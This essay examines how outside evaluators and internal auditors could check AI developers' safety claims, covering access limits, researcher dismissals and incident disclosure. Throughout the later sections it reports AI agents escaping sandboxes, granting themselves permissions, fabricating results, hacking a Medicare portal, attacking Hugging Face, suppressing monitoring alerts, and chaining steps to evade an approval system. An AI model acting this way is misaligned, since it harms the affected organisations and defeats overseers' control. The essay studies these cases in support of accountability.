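The November agreements create this pressure again, probably unintentionally. Transluce's six weeks end around the middle of January 2027. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up early that year with a longer assessment and broader access, but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be negotiating its second assessment while it writes its report on the first. METR is in a similar position because its second project, a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on an agreement about scope. The letter's demand for protection from retaliation would apply here, but it is hard to see how a contract could provide that protection, since a company can always find another reason not to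 continue.

OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined, according to a report by The Information that thezvi cites. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer could influence it far more than a consulting fee would. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on tests of training methods meant to prevent scheming, so it will partly be examining a process it has already helped to study. But that collaboration produced some unwelcome results, including evidence that models increasingly favour whatever their grader prefers over what users ask for.

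OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are sensible, but the conflict-of-interest check could exclude a former OpenAI employee who knows where to look for problems. Transluce can at least take a dispute over the conditions to the board's committee.

Anthropic itself considers direct payment a temporary solution. In the long term, it wants funding to come from a common pool or from governments. With a pool, no evaluator would depend on a single client's fees, but a developer could still choose the most agreeable evaluator the pool supports. To prevent that, somebody else would have to assign evaluators to companies. Andrew Freedman of Fathom wants the government to license evaluators, and told CNBC that without public oversight they could start "rubber-stamping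 stuff" to keep the laboratories' favour. Evaluators that did so could lose their licences, but developers could still choose among the licensed evaluators.

### Employee-like access

Most critics of the November agreements compared them with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. During his last week at OpenAI, Balesni had seen outside evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why they needed to, given what Altman had promised.

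The critics are right on the facts. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Seven weeks before its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo called for employee-level access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). One reason was that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and safeguards as on the model. Apollo then accepted considerably less access and called the result a first step. As Mother Jones pointed out, METR wrote in October that an evaluator should ideally be able to use a developer's code and infrastructure much as an employee studying the same questions would.

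The missing access matters most for problems that nobody expects. Evaluators checking an agreed claim can request the relevant records, but they can't request records of an incident they have never heard of, and conversations among employees are one of the most likely places to learn of one. Von Arx made the same point about interviews, saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". Slack also contains private remarks and secrets unrelated to safety, so OpenAI could fairly object to opening all of it, but it could let evaluators search only the channels where teams discuss incidents and monitoring, under the redaction rules it already applies.

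OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations currently have no standards and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging key safety claims. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list.

The field has no settled standard, as Anthropic said in September. This explains why the four contracts differ, which Mother Jones criticised, and why some terms look improvised. It doesn't explain why OpenAI gave less access than Altman had promised, because his promise used employee access as the standard, and OpenAI knows what its employees can see. Anthropic had no industry standard either when it granted METR employee-level access in October. Korbak, another of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's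 words an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to withdraw quietly. That is plausible, though his dismissal gives him reason to think badly of the company.

The agreements still improve on OpenAI's supplier terms of 2025, though Apollo and Transluce gained more control over their text than over the evidence they may examine. They can now publish conclusions that OpenAI dislikes, describe the restrictions on their work and tell readers when a redaction matters.

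Transluce's follow-up assessment in early 2027 will be the first test of OpenAI's promise to deepen access. OpenAI and Transluce intend it to last about eight weeks and to include information on how test results influence the decision to release a model. None of the first four assessments will check whether OpenAI acts on its own safety tests, but an outsider could begin to do so with that information.

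## How internal and external teams share information

An AI company's own safety staff know where it keeps its records and which colleague to ask about a strange result, but they report to the company whose product they are testing. Outside auditors are more independent, but they depend on what the company gives them and often don't know what else exists. The coordination gap is the loss of information between these two groups. For example, an employee who knows about a fault may never meet the auditor, and an auditor who finds one may never learn whether the company fixed it.

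Better contracts can narrow this gap, but much depends on who at the company deals with the auditor and who they report to.

### Safety testing and internal audit

Internal safety teams test the model, for instance by measuring how much it would help someone build a biological weapon. Internal auditors examine the company, and would check whether the safety team ran every test that company policy requires and whether managers waited for the results before approving the release. In most large companies, internal auditors report to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee, so the managers they examine cannot easily suppress their findings.

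In his 2023 paper *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed that AI companies adopt this arrangement. He started from a common model of corporate governance, in which operational managers are responsible for the risks their work creates, specialists in risk and compliance advise and challenge them, and internal auditors give the board an opinion independent of both. Schuett argued that internal auditors could discover ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He conceded that they add friction, that senior managers can compromise their independence and that they are only useful if they can recognise a bad practice. This last difficulty is probably worse in AI than elsewhere, because there is much less agreement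 on how to run a test for deception than on how to keep a financial ledger.

Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have internal audit functions. These traditionally deal with accounts, legal compliance and computer security, and it is unclear how closely they examine the safety of AI models. It is also unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI has an internal audit function that checks its safety commitments, though both have others who do part of this work. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results, but it advises management. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees its safety policy, but under the versions in force in 2024 and 2025 the officer also helped to approve releases, and internal auditors should not review decisions they took part in.

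The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adopts something close to Schuett's proposal. It asks companies to make someone responsible for assuring the board about how they handle serious risks, supported by an internal audit function "or equivalent". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code and Meta refused. Because the code accepts an equivalent, signing it doesn't prove that a company has set up a new department. This matters to outsiders too because, as thezvi noted, OpenAI's embedded assessors won't do the work of an internal audit function either.

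### From the agreed scope to the confirmed fix

A finding can get lost at any of five steps: the company and the auditor agree on the scope, the company supplies data, one of them runs the tests, the auditor hands over the results, and somebody confirms that the company has fixed the problem. METR helped review the methodology OpenAI used to test how dangerous gpt-oss could become if malicious actors got hold of it, and METR's contribution is unusually well documented at each step.

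An auditor has to agree on the scope of its review before it knows where the problems are. Employees often have a good idea, but if none of them suggests the right question, the auditor may never ask it. OpenAI told the reviewers of gpt-oss that it would consider recommendations if they concerned catastrophic risk, improved the tests or added new ones, and were feasible within 14 business days using obtainable data. An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited suggestions for safeguards. The time limit was sensible for a company about to release a model, but it excluded any problem that would take a month to investigate. METR, one of the reviewers, did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the company had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively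 and then publishes the result for others to build on.

When the company supplies the data, it can unintentionally leave out something important, because its staff may not realise what an outsider needs. OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of its research paper, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, an older model on which it had tried out the method. This let METR suggest improvements before the main experiment, but METR had to guess how well the method would work on gpt-oss. The reviewers could at least question OpenAI's researchers at a meeting. In the Hugging Face investigation, the records that the outside researchers first received were so incomplete that they had to keep asking for more.

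During testing, outsiders mostly lack context, so they may misread an ordinary log entry as suspicious or overlook a suspicious one that an engineer would recognise at once. Using AI to read large numbers of records doesn't solve this. Mother Jones reported that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, wrote that the results from his team's AI agents were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". In the gpt-oss review, OpenAI ran the experiments itself, so its staff had the necessary context, but METR could not observe the results independently.

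METR gave OpenAI 17 recommendations, six of which it considered highly urgent. They went to OpenAI's researchers, who could change the experiment, and to the Safety Advisory Group, which advised on the release. A recommendation can still have less effect if the recipients treat all 17 alike, or if the summary that reaches a senior manager omits the reasons. The public also missed a comparison between the published research paper and its earlier draft, which METR had wanted to include to show how OpenAI had responded to one of its criticisms. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it regards the contents of drafts as confidential.

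An auditor needs to check again to confirm that a company has fixed a fault. OpenAI reported that it had adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations. METR's table shows 8 adopted and one partly addressed, which may explain the difference. METR checked the urgent ones against the published paper and found that OpenAI had implemented five. For example, OpenAI corrected errors in ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions, and reran it on all the models. This test mattered because it was the only one of the four biology tests METR considered on which OpenAI's earlier model o3 had not beaten the experts' score.

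OpenAI only partly followed one urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for when a model counts as "High" risk. It first answered that it decides by a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it set them. METR could therefore check the changes to the tests fairly well, but not whether OpenAI had applied a consistent standard to the results. An internal auditor would be well placed to check this, because they could read the thresholds and see when they were written.

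### Sixty-one pages for OpenAI

Two researchers from METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's agent monitoring from 21 July to 11 August 2026. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) lists access to the company's code, internal documents and the monitor's configuration, and technical interviews with about a dozen researchers and engineers. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, OpenAI had the two accompanied on site and issued them devices that "never left the premises". These precautions protected OpenAI's secrets while still allowing the reviewers to see the evidence.

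The 61-page report on the vulnerabilities went to OpenAI's researchers and security staff, who were best placed to fix them. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the review ended. Most of that difference is easy to defend, since nobody outside the company needs instructions for defeating its monitor. It is harder to see why METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that OpenAI had redacted something from the summary, since telling readers that a passage is missing would not help an attacker. The two organisations said they expected more transparency in later evaluations, and the November agreements with Apollo and Transluce partly met that expectation.

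The reviewers had not verified OpenAI's patches for the faults in its production safeguards. A patch can stop the attack an auditor demonstrated but not a slight variation of it, and the person who wrote the patch is not the best judge of whether it works. Someone with the same access would have to repeat the attacks to find out. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system during the review, which covered only the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI had therefore already changed the system by the time the public read the summary, and outsiders could not easily assess either the weaknesses or the repairs.

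The findings probably improved OpenAI's safeguards, as the company says. The review was well designed for that purpose because the reviewers could talk to the engineers, who got all the details. But the public has only OpenAI's word that the faults are gone. OpenAI could publish the result of a later check without revealing how any of the attacks worked.

### What financial auditors may take from insiders

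Financial auditors face the same gap every year. A large company's internal auditors have already examined many of the records that the external auditor needs, and repeating all their work would be wasteful. But if the external auditor accepted that work without checking it, the company would in effect be auditing itself. International Standard on Auditing 610, *Using the Work of Internal Auditors*, sets out when an external auditor may rely on internal auditors' work.

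The external auditor must first judge whether the internal auditors' position in the company supports their objectivity, whether they are competent, and whether they work systematically and with quality control. If any of these is lacking, she may not use their work. Even if all are present, she must make the significant judgements herself, and rely less on the internal auditors where the work requires more judgement or the risk of a serious error in the accounts is higher. She must repeat some of the work she uses, and using it doesn't reduce her responsibility for the final opinion.

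An AI company's safety team would easily pass the test of competence but probably fail the test of objectivity, because it works for the managers who want to release the model. Strictly speaking, the standard would not apply, since safety testing is not internal audit. A financial auditor would have to check the team's results before relying on them, as she would with any other information from the company. Similarly, METR could have checked the benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied for GPT-5.6 Sol by rerunning some of the tests.

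Internal auditors would let outside evaluators use their time better. Suppose a company's internal auditors have established that its safety team ran all 40 tests required by its policy before a release. An outside evaluator with six weeks on site could repeat the check for four or five of the tests and accept the auditors' findings on the rest, which would leave time for questions that require more judgement, such as whether a model's written reasoning shows an intention to deceive. Without internal auditors, the evaluator must either check all 40 tests or take the safety team's word that it ran them.

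The standard also covers "direct assistance", in which internal auditors carry out tasks under the external auditor's supervision. The UK forbids this. Where the law allows it, the company must first agree in writing that the internal auditors may follow the external auditor's instructions and that it will not interfere with their work. The internal auditors must also agree in writing to keep matters confidential as the external auditor instructs and to report any threat to their objectivity. An engineer who helps an AI evaluator understand a set of logs does something similar, and with a written agreement of this kind she would know whose instructions to follow.

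The Global Internal Audit Standards, which the profession's international institute put into force in January 2025, require the head of internal audit to coordinate with other providers of assurance, including external ones, and to consider relying on their work. If she cannot coordinate with them sufficiently, she must raise the matter with senior management and, if necessary, the board. If she relies on their work, she must record why, and she remains responsible for her conclusions. The standards also require internal auditors to confirm that management has carried out their recommendations.

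At an AI company, someone with these duties could have kept a list of the faults in the 61-page report, tested each fix and told the board which fixes failed. Confidentiality would not hinder her, because she would already have access to the secret details. The public would still have to trust an insider, though a more credible one than the team that wrote the fixes.

The comparison with financial auditing is limited because an AI company can release a model without an outsider's sign-off. The law requires many companies to have their accounts audited, and an auditor who cannot get enough evidence can refuse to give a clean opinion, which alarms investors and banks. Rules on coordination would reduce accidental losses of information, but an AI evaluator would still have little power over a company that didn't want to share.

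### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Financial auditing rules assume that employees can talk to the auditor without risking their jobs. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators.

Korbak wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had said or done wrong and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI really fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

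Balesni also links his dismissal to his contact with outside evaluators. He says OpenAI told him during his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", KJZZ reported. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three researchers said he was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, the Associated Press reported. Wang wrote that the dismissals signaled to the remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

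OpenAI maintains that the three researchers broke its rules on sensitive information and that safety concerns played no part in their firing. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said a thorough investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It also said it forgives mistakes made in good faith and that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations. It gave no details of the violations because it generally keeps employment matters private.

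Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has not published the results of its investigation. The researchers, who lost their jobs, have every reason to describe their conduct favourably, and it is hard for anyone to prove that they did not leak something. The two accounts may also conflict less than they seem to. To explain to an evaluator why a monitor misses certain behaviour, an engineer may have to reveal something about how the model is built. The evaluator would consider this necessary context, but the company's lawyers might consider it a trade secret. An engineer who talks to evaluators every week often has to decide which it is.

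In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026), OpenAI promises employees protection from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith, and expects them to use the channels listed there. It is doubtful that this helps someone in Korbak's position, because an employee who answers an evaluator's technical question is not obviously raising a concern. Whistleblower law may not cover the conversation either.

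The effect on other employees depends more on what they believe happened than on what actually happened. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were confused about what to believe and feared that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to the dismissed researchers and outside groups. His account is second-hand, he is in a dispute with the company, and OpenAI rejected his description. Still, an engineer who knows only that METR's main contact lost his job, and that both sides mention how he handled information, would sensibly say less to the next evaluator. If the violations were serious and unusual, OpenAI could reassure its staff by explaining in general terms, without naming anyone, what kind of disclosure it considers a breach.

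### Approved interviewees

OpenAI's list of approved interviewees for Apollo, and the similar limit that Mother Jones reported for Transluce, have practical advantages. A list spares engineers repeated requests and can direct the evaluator to the people who know most about a subject. It might also make employees more candid, because those on it know they have permission to talk, but that permission is reassuring only if they also know what they may say. Korbak was the official contact, and by his account OpenAI still dismissed him over how he handled that role.

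A company can also hide a problem unintentionally when it lists people for an evaluator to interview. Suppose 40 people work on monitoring and only one of them knows that a colleague repeated a failed test until the model passed. If the company chooses 12 interviewees at random, there is a 70% chance that the evaluator never meets her. If four people know, there is still about a 22% chance that the evaluator meets none of them. Apollo's right to suggest names would not help much, because Apollo doesn't know who knows about the problem. A company will also probably not choose at random. It will tend to pick senior people who speak well and understand its position, and they may be the least likely to know about the repeated test.

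People on the list may also speak less freely, because OpenAI can often guess who gave the evaluator an awkward fact. Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking to anyone not on the list, which would probably most deter the employees with the most worrying information. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to interview more people, but those requests also go through the company.

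Before a financial audit begins, by contrast, management must agree to give the auditor unrestricted access to anyone in the company whose evidence the auditor considers necessary. AI developers have secrets that an accountant rarely sees, so they might reasonably insist that an evaluator interview people on the premises, make no recordings and submit its notes to a security check. They could still let the evaluator choose whom to interview from a full staff list. If the evaluator interviewed some people at random as well as those it thought had relevant information, a manager who saw the schedule could not easily tell who had disclosed an awkward fact.

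## What outsiders cannot see about AI systems in use

A test made before release describes a model only as it was before the public began to use it, even if the auditor can interview every employee and publish every finding. To judge the risk after release, outsiders would need to know how much people and agents use the system and for what, how often its safeguards fail, what the developer has changed since the audit, which incidents have occurred, and how the company uses its models internally. Developers publish little of this, and an auditor hired to test a new model usually has no reason to see it.

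### One failure in a million

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerously wrong advice in one conversation out of a million, for instance by telling a user with signs of a heart attack to wait until morning. An auditor who runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing this even once. If people have a billion conversations a day with the chatbot, it happens about 1,000 times a day.

The auditor would need about three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one such failure. If the auditor finds no failures in 10,000 conversations, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At a billion conversations a day, that rate would mean 300,000 failures a day.

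Real auditors do better than this because they don't choose conversations at random. An auditor testing for bad medical advice will ask about chest pain in many different ways, and may find in an afternoon a fault that ordinary users rarely trigger. But she can't tell how often users encounter it, because that depends on how many of them describe chest pain and in what words, and only the developer has those conversations.

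The right response also depends on how often the fault occurs. A thousand failures a day might justify withdrawing the model. In a specialised product with 10,000 conversations a day, the same fault would appear about once every 100 days, and a warning might be enough.

### What companies publish about use

The best measure of what companies disclose about how their AI systems are used is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at several American universities have compiled since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on whether they publish each of 100 kinds of information. Two researchers independently scored every company on every item and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, and their corrections and additional disclosures raised the average score by almost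 ten points.

The companies' final average score was about 41 out of 100. They scored lower on the five items about usage data, such as how much the model is used and in which countries, and on the seven about impact, such as which products, businesses and governments use it. Another seven items cover monitoring after release, such as whether the company discloses security incidents and misuse.

| | Usage data | Impact | Monitoring after release |
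|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 60% | 29% | 57% |
| **Google** | 0% | 29% | 43% |
| **Meta** | 0% | 14% | 29% |
| **OpenAI** | 20% | 14% | 71% |
| **Average of all 13** | 25% | 29% | 43% |

IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to other businesses, scored at least 80% on both usage and impact. Yet both said they lack information about how much their customers use the models and for what. The Index can give a point to a company that admits such a gap and names whoever has the information, so a good score doesn't always mean the facts are public.

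The scores are also getting old. They cover the companies' main models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, although Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian article from October, still presented this edition as current. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the test became harder: 55 of the 100 items were new, and the researchers made several others stricter. Companies also became less cooperative, with only 7 of the 23 that the researchers contacted submitting a report, compared with 14 of 19 the year before.

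No company published detailed statistics on how much people use its main model. An outsider who knew a chatbot's exact failure rate could therefore only guess whether the chatbot fails fifty times a day or a thousand. A usage figure rounded to one significant digit would be enough to estimate the number of failures, and would probably tell competitors little they could not estimate themselves.

Anthropic publishes more than its main competitors about what people use its models for. Wan and colleagues mention the company's findings from one million consumer conversations and its analysis of the economic tasks people give Claude. Such studies can show where a failure would do the most harm, since a wrong answer about a drug dose matters more than one about a film. Outsiders cannot repeat them because the conversations are rightly private, but an auditor bound by confidentiality could check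 a sample of the conversations against the published categories.

### Safeguards and updates

Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI were the only companies in the Index that published tests of how well their models' safeguards work, and no company published enough for outsiders to repeat such tests. The safeguards' failure rate in actual use would be more informative, but it is hard to measure even for the developer. A developer can count the dangerous requests its filter blocked, but has to estimate how many it missed by having people check a random sample of conversations. The number of users a company has banned is a poor substitute, because a rise could mean more misuse or better detection.

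Some failures become public because customers complain. In July 2026 an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recorded that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent. According to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), OpenAI had already warned about the risks. METR had tested the model in June, but a test of how long a task the model can complete cannot show how often it deletes customers' databases. The OECD monitor cannot show this either, because it collects reported cases and has no record of the occasions when nothing went wrong.

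An audit also becomes less informative each time the developer changes the product. Every company in the Index publishes a change log, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, do not explain how they number and retire versions. Wan and colleagues warn that these companies' customers may have difficulty making sure they are using the right version. An accurate log can still leave out what matters for safety. If a developer loosens a filter in July because users complained about refusals, and logs the change as "improved helpfulness", a customer who reads a favourable audit from May has no reason to doubt that it still applies. The auditor may not know about the change either, unless its contract requires the developer to report changes.

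The Index therefore also covers quantization, which means storing a model's weights with less precision so that it costs less to run. This can change the model's behaviour slightly. If customers get a quantized version and the auditor tested the full one, the audit may not exactly describe the product customers use.

### Forty-four incidents

METR's Frontier Risk Report contains the most useful public collection of incidents from several companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that it covers 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from other systems. Others gave themselves extra permissions, made up results or tried to hide what they had done.

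It is hard to say whether 44 incidents is a lot. METR's assessment drew on information from the four companies, its own tests, system cards and other published work, so the number is not a complete count for any company or period. The total number of agent runs is also missing. Forty-four incidents in a thousand runs would be alarming, while 44 in a billion would be remarkably few, unless the companies had overlooked most of them. A company that watches its agents closely will find more incidents than a careless company with identical agents, so companies have a reason to look less closely if the public ranks them by these counts.

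In these cases an outside auditor knew about the incidents and was able to tell the public a good deal about them. But the companies could redact or anonymise what they had shared, so METR may also have learned of incidents it was not free to describe.

Readers also can't tell whether the 44 incidents have many causes or only a few. METR wants companies to log all such cases systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The investigators would run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without part of that data to see whether it still misbehaves. METR admits that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Keeping a log would take much less work and would be enough to answer some basic questions, such as whether incidents are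 becoming more frequent for the same amount of use.

### How long the public waited

On 18 June 2026, US time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that an Australian minister released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the message almost 36 hours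 later.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September, 97 days after it happened. OpenAI apparently did not know about it for up to 55 of those days, and it knew for at least 29 more without telling the Australian government. The government was responsible for the remaining 13 days. The news took nine days to get from the inbox to the prime minister's office.

Better monitoring would have shortened the first period, but OpenAI chose to let the 29 days pass. OpenAI says it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and concedes that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. That makes the delay less serious, but OpenAI still knew about the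 vulnerability for a month before Services Australia did. Albanese told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

METR and Redwood, the outside auditors investigating the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI in August, had little chance of discovering the Medicare breach, which OpenAI recorded that month. The breach had happened before the period they could examine, and their agreement excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, as the breach suggests it was. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI told them about the breach. If someone did, OpenAI could have redacted it from their report as non-public information.

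The public learned of the Hugging Face attack much sooner because the victim noticed it, though no outside auditor was watching at the time. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days after the attack ended and before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intruders had affected its data. OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

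In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Many of the pages were gone, but the researchers rebuilt them from the public edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Reuters reported that the company's leadership had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The researchers were free to publish because they had relied on public evidence. Under OpenAI's supplier terms, an auditor who had found the same posts in the company's internal records would have needed its permission to publish.

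Google took longer to confirm that tests of its Gemini models had led to breaches in May 2026, doing so only in September, after a press report. It is unclear whether an outside auditor knew about the breaches. Developers often hire outside firms to test their models' hacking ability, and such a firm may have its own reasons to stay silent. ITPro has named the security company Irregular as the source of misconfigurations that led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If an evaluator's own mistake contributed to a breach, publishing the details would embarrass both the evaluator and its client.

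How long these incidents took to become public depended less on their seriousness than on whether anyone outside the AI company could see them. An attack on an alert company became public within days, while a breach the victim had overlooked took more than three months. According to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*, AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them. The known cases are probably not typical, because incidents that leave no trace outside the AI company are the least likely to become known.

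### California's count of eighty

The largest published number of incidents comes from a lawsuit. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public about their safety. He called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI itself told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

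OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI has published since July, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying misbehaving agents (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). But Bonta argues in the complaint that the true extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent.

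Pusateri may be right that OpenAI is no worse than its competitors. The company reviewed billions of runs after the Hugging Face attack, and anyone who searches that thoroughly will find more incidents. Without comparable counts from Anthropic, Google and Meta, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has less control over its agents or has only looked harder.

But Bonta has a point about transparency. The public cannot reconcile his number with what OpenAI had published. In September the company disclosed six previously unreported incidents from the preceding six months. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that these included models concealing mistakes, inventing a citation and seeking credentials they were not authorised to have. In the framework it published at the same time, OpenAI promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The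 state's count may include trivial cases or incidents that were already public, or may use a different definition of losing control. A list with a date and one sentence for each case would settle this, and most entries would probably reveal nothing about how the models were built.

OpenAI left such incidents out of METR's November assessment, although METR had asked to analyse them. The attorney general, unlike METR, could compel answers, and had served OpenAI with a subpoena in October. As far as outsiders can tell, no auditor has seen all 80 cases.

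### Agents inside the company

The agents in the Medicare case were not available to customers, and neither was the model that mainly drove the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes that model as internal-only. But when 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI, the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* stated that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July. Rules that apply only once a company releases a model would not have covered the main model in the attack.

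Companies now use such agents on a large scale. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents are doing research and engineering work inside the company at any given time, and that 90% of its research and development involves Claude in some way. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent seriously breaks a rule once in 10,000 hours of work. Most managers would be satisfied with a human employee who had that record, which amounts to one serious violation about every five years, but 30,000 agents would together commit about three an hour.

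Anthropic also said that it uses between 6% and 12% of its computing resources for safety monitoring, depending on the task. Most companies disclose less than this, but the figure measures only effort. Readers would learn more from the share of agents' actions that the monitors review and how often the monitors catch violations that staff stage as tests.

OpenAI has described a case in which monitoring a model's actions one step at a time was not enough. A model working on long tasks can learn what an approval system fails to catch and combine steps that each look acceptable into a result that nobody would have approved. After incidents of this kind, OpenAI paused the internal deployment of a new model and rebuilt its safeguards to examine the whole sequence of actions. Customers did not have the model and could not have reported the problem, so the public knows about it only because OpenAI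 chose to publish it.

Even a developer's own count of incidents may be too low. According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. An agent that does this leaves fewer records for later review, and an auditor who relies on those records will miss the same incidents as the developer.

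The independent evidence on internal use is limited and goes out of date quickly. The Frontier Risk Report describes the agents of February and March 2026. METR concluded that these agents could not have made a rogue deployment very hard to shut down, but expected this to change substantially within months. It tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. OpenAI's November agreements should produce more recent evidence, but only on the models and questions that OpenAI has agreed to let its assessors examine.

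## Trusting a conclusion without seeing the evidence

Much of the evidence about AI systems in use will stay hidden, because it consists of private conversations or would help attackers and competitors. The public may not need to see it. Shareholders rely on a company's accounts without reading its invoices, because an auditor has checked them. Brundage and colleagues want something similar for AI. They argue that transparency alone can't create well-founded trust, since many details should remain confidential and require expertise to interpret. Auditors would examine those details in private and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

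### Private working papers, public opinion

A financial auditor records her tests, evidence and reasoning in working papers. These stay confidential, although regulators can inspect them. The public gets a report of a few pages, much of it in standard wording, with her opinion on whether the accounts are fairly presented. The opinion takes one of four forms, depending on whether she found errors or could not get enough evidence, and on whether the problem affects only part of the accounts or undermines them as a whole.

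The table applies the four forms to a hypothetical AI developer's claim that its monitoring system covers all the agents it uses internally.

| Opinion | When a financial auditor gives it | What an AI auditor might write |
|---|---|---|
| **Unqualified** | She has enough evidence and found no significant error | The monitor covers all internal agents, as claimed |
| **Qualified** | There is a significant error or gap in the evidence, but only in part of the accounts | The claim is accurate except possibly for one team, whose records we did not receive |
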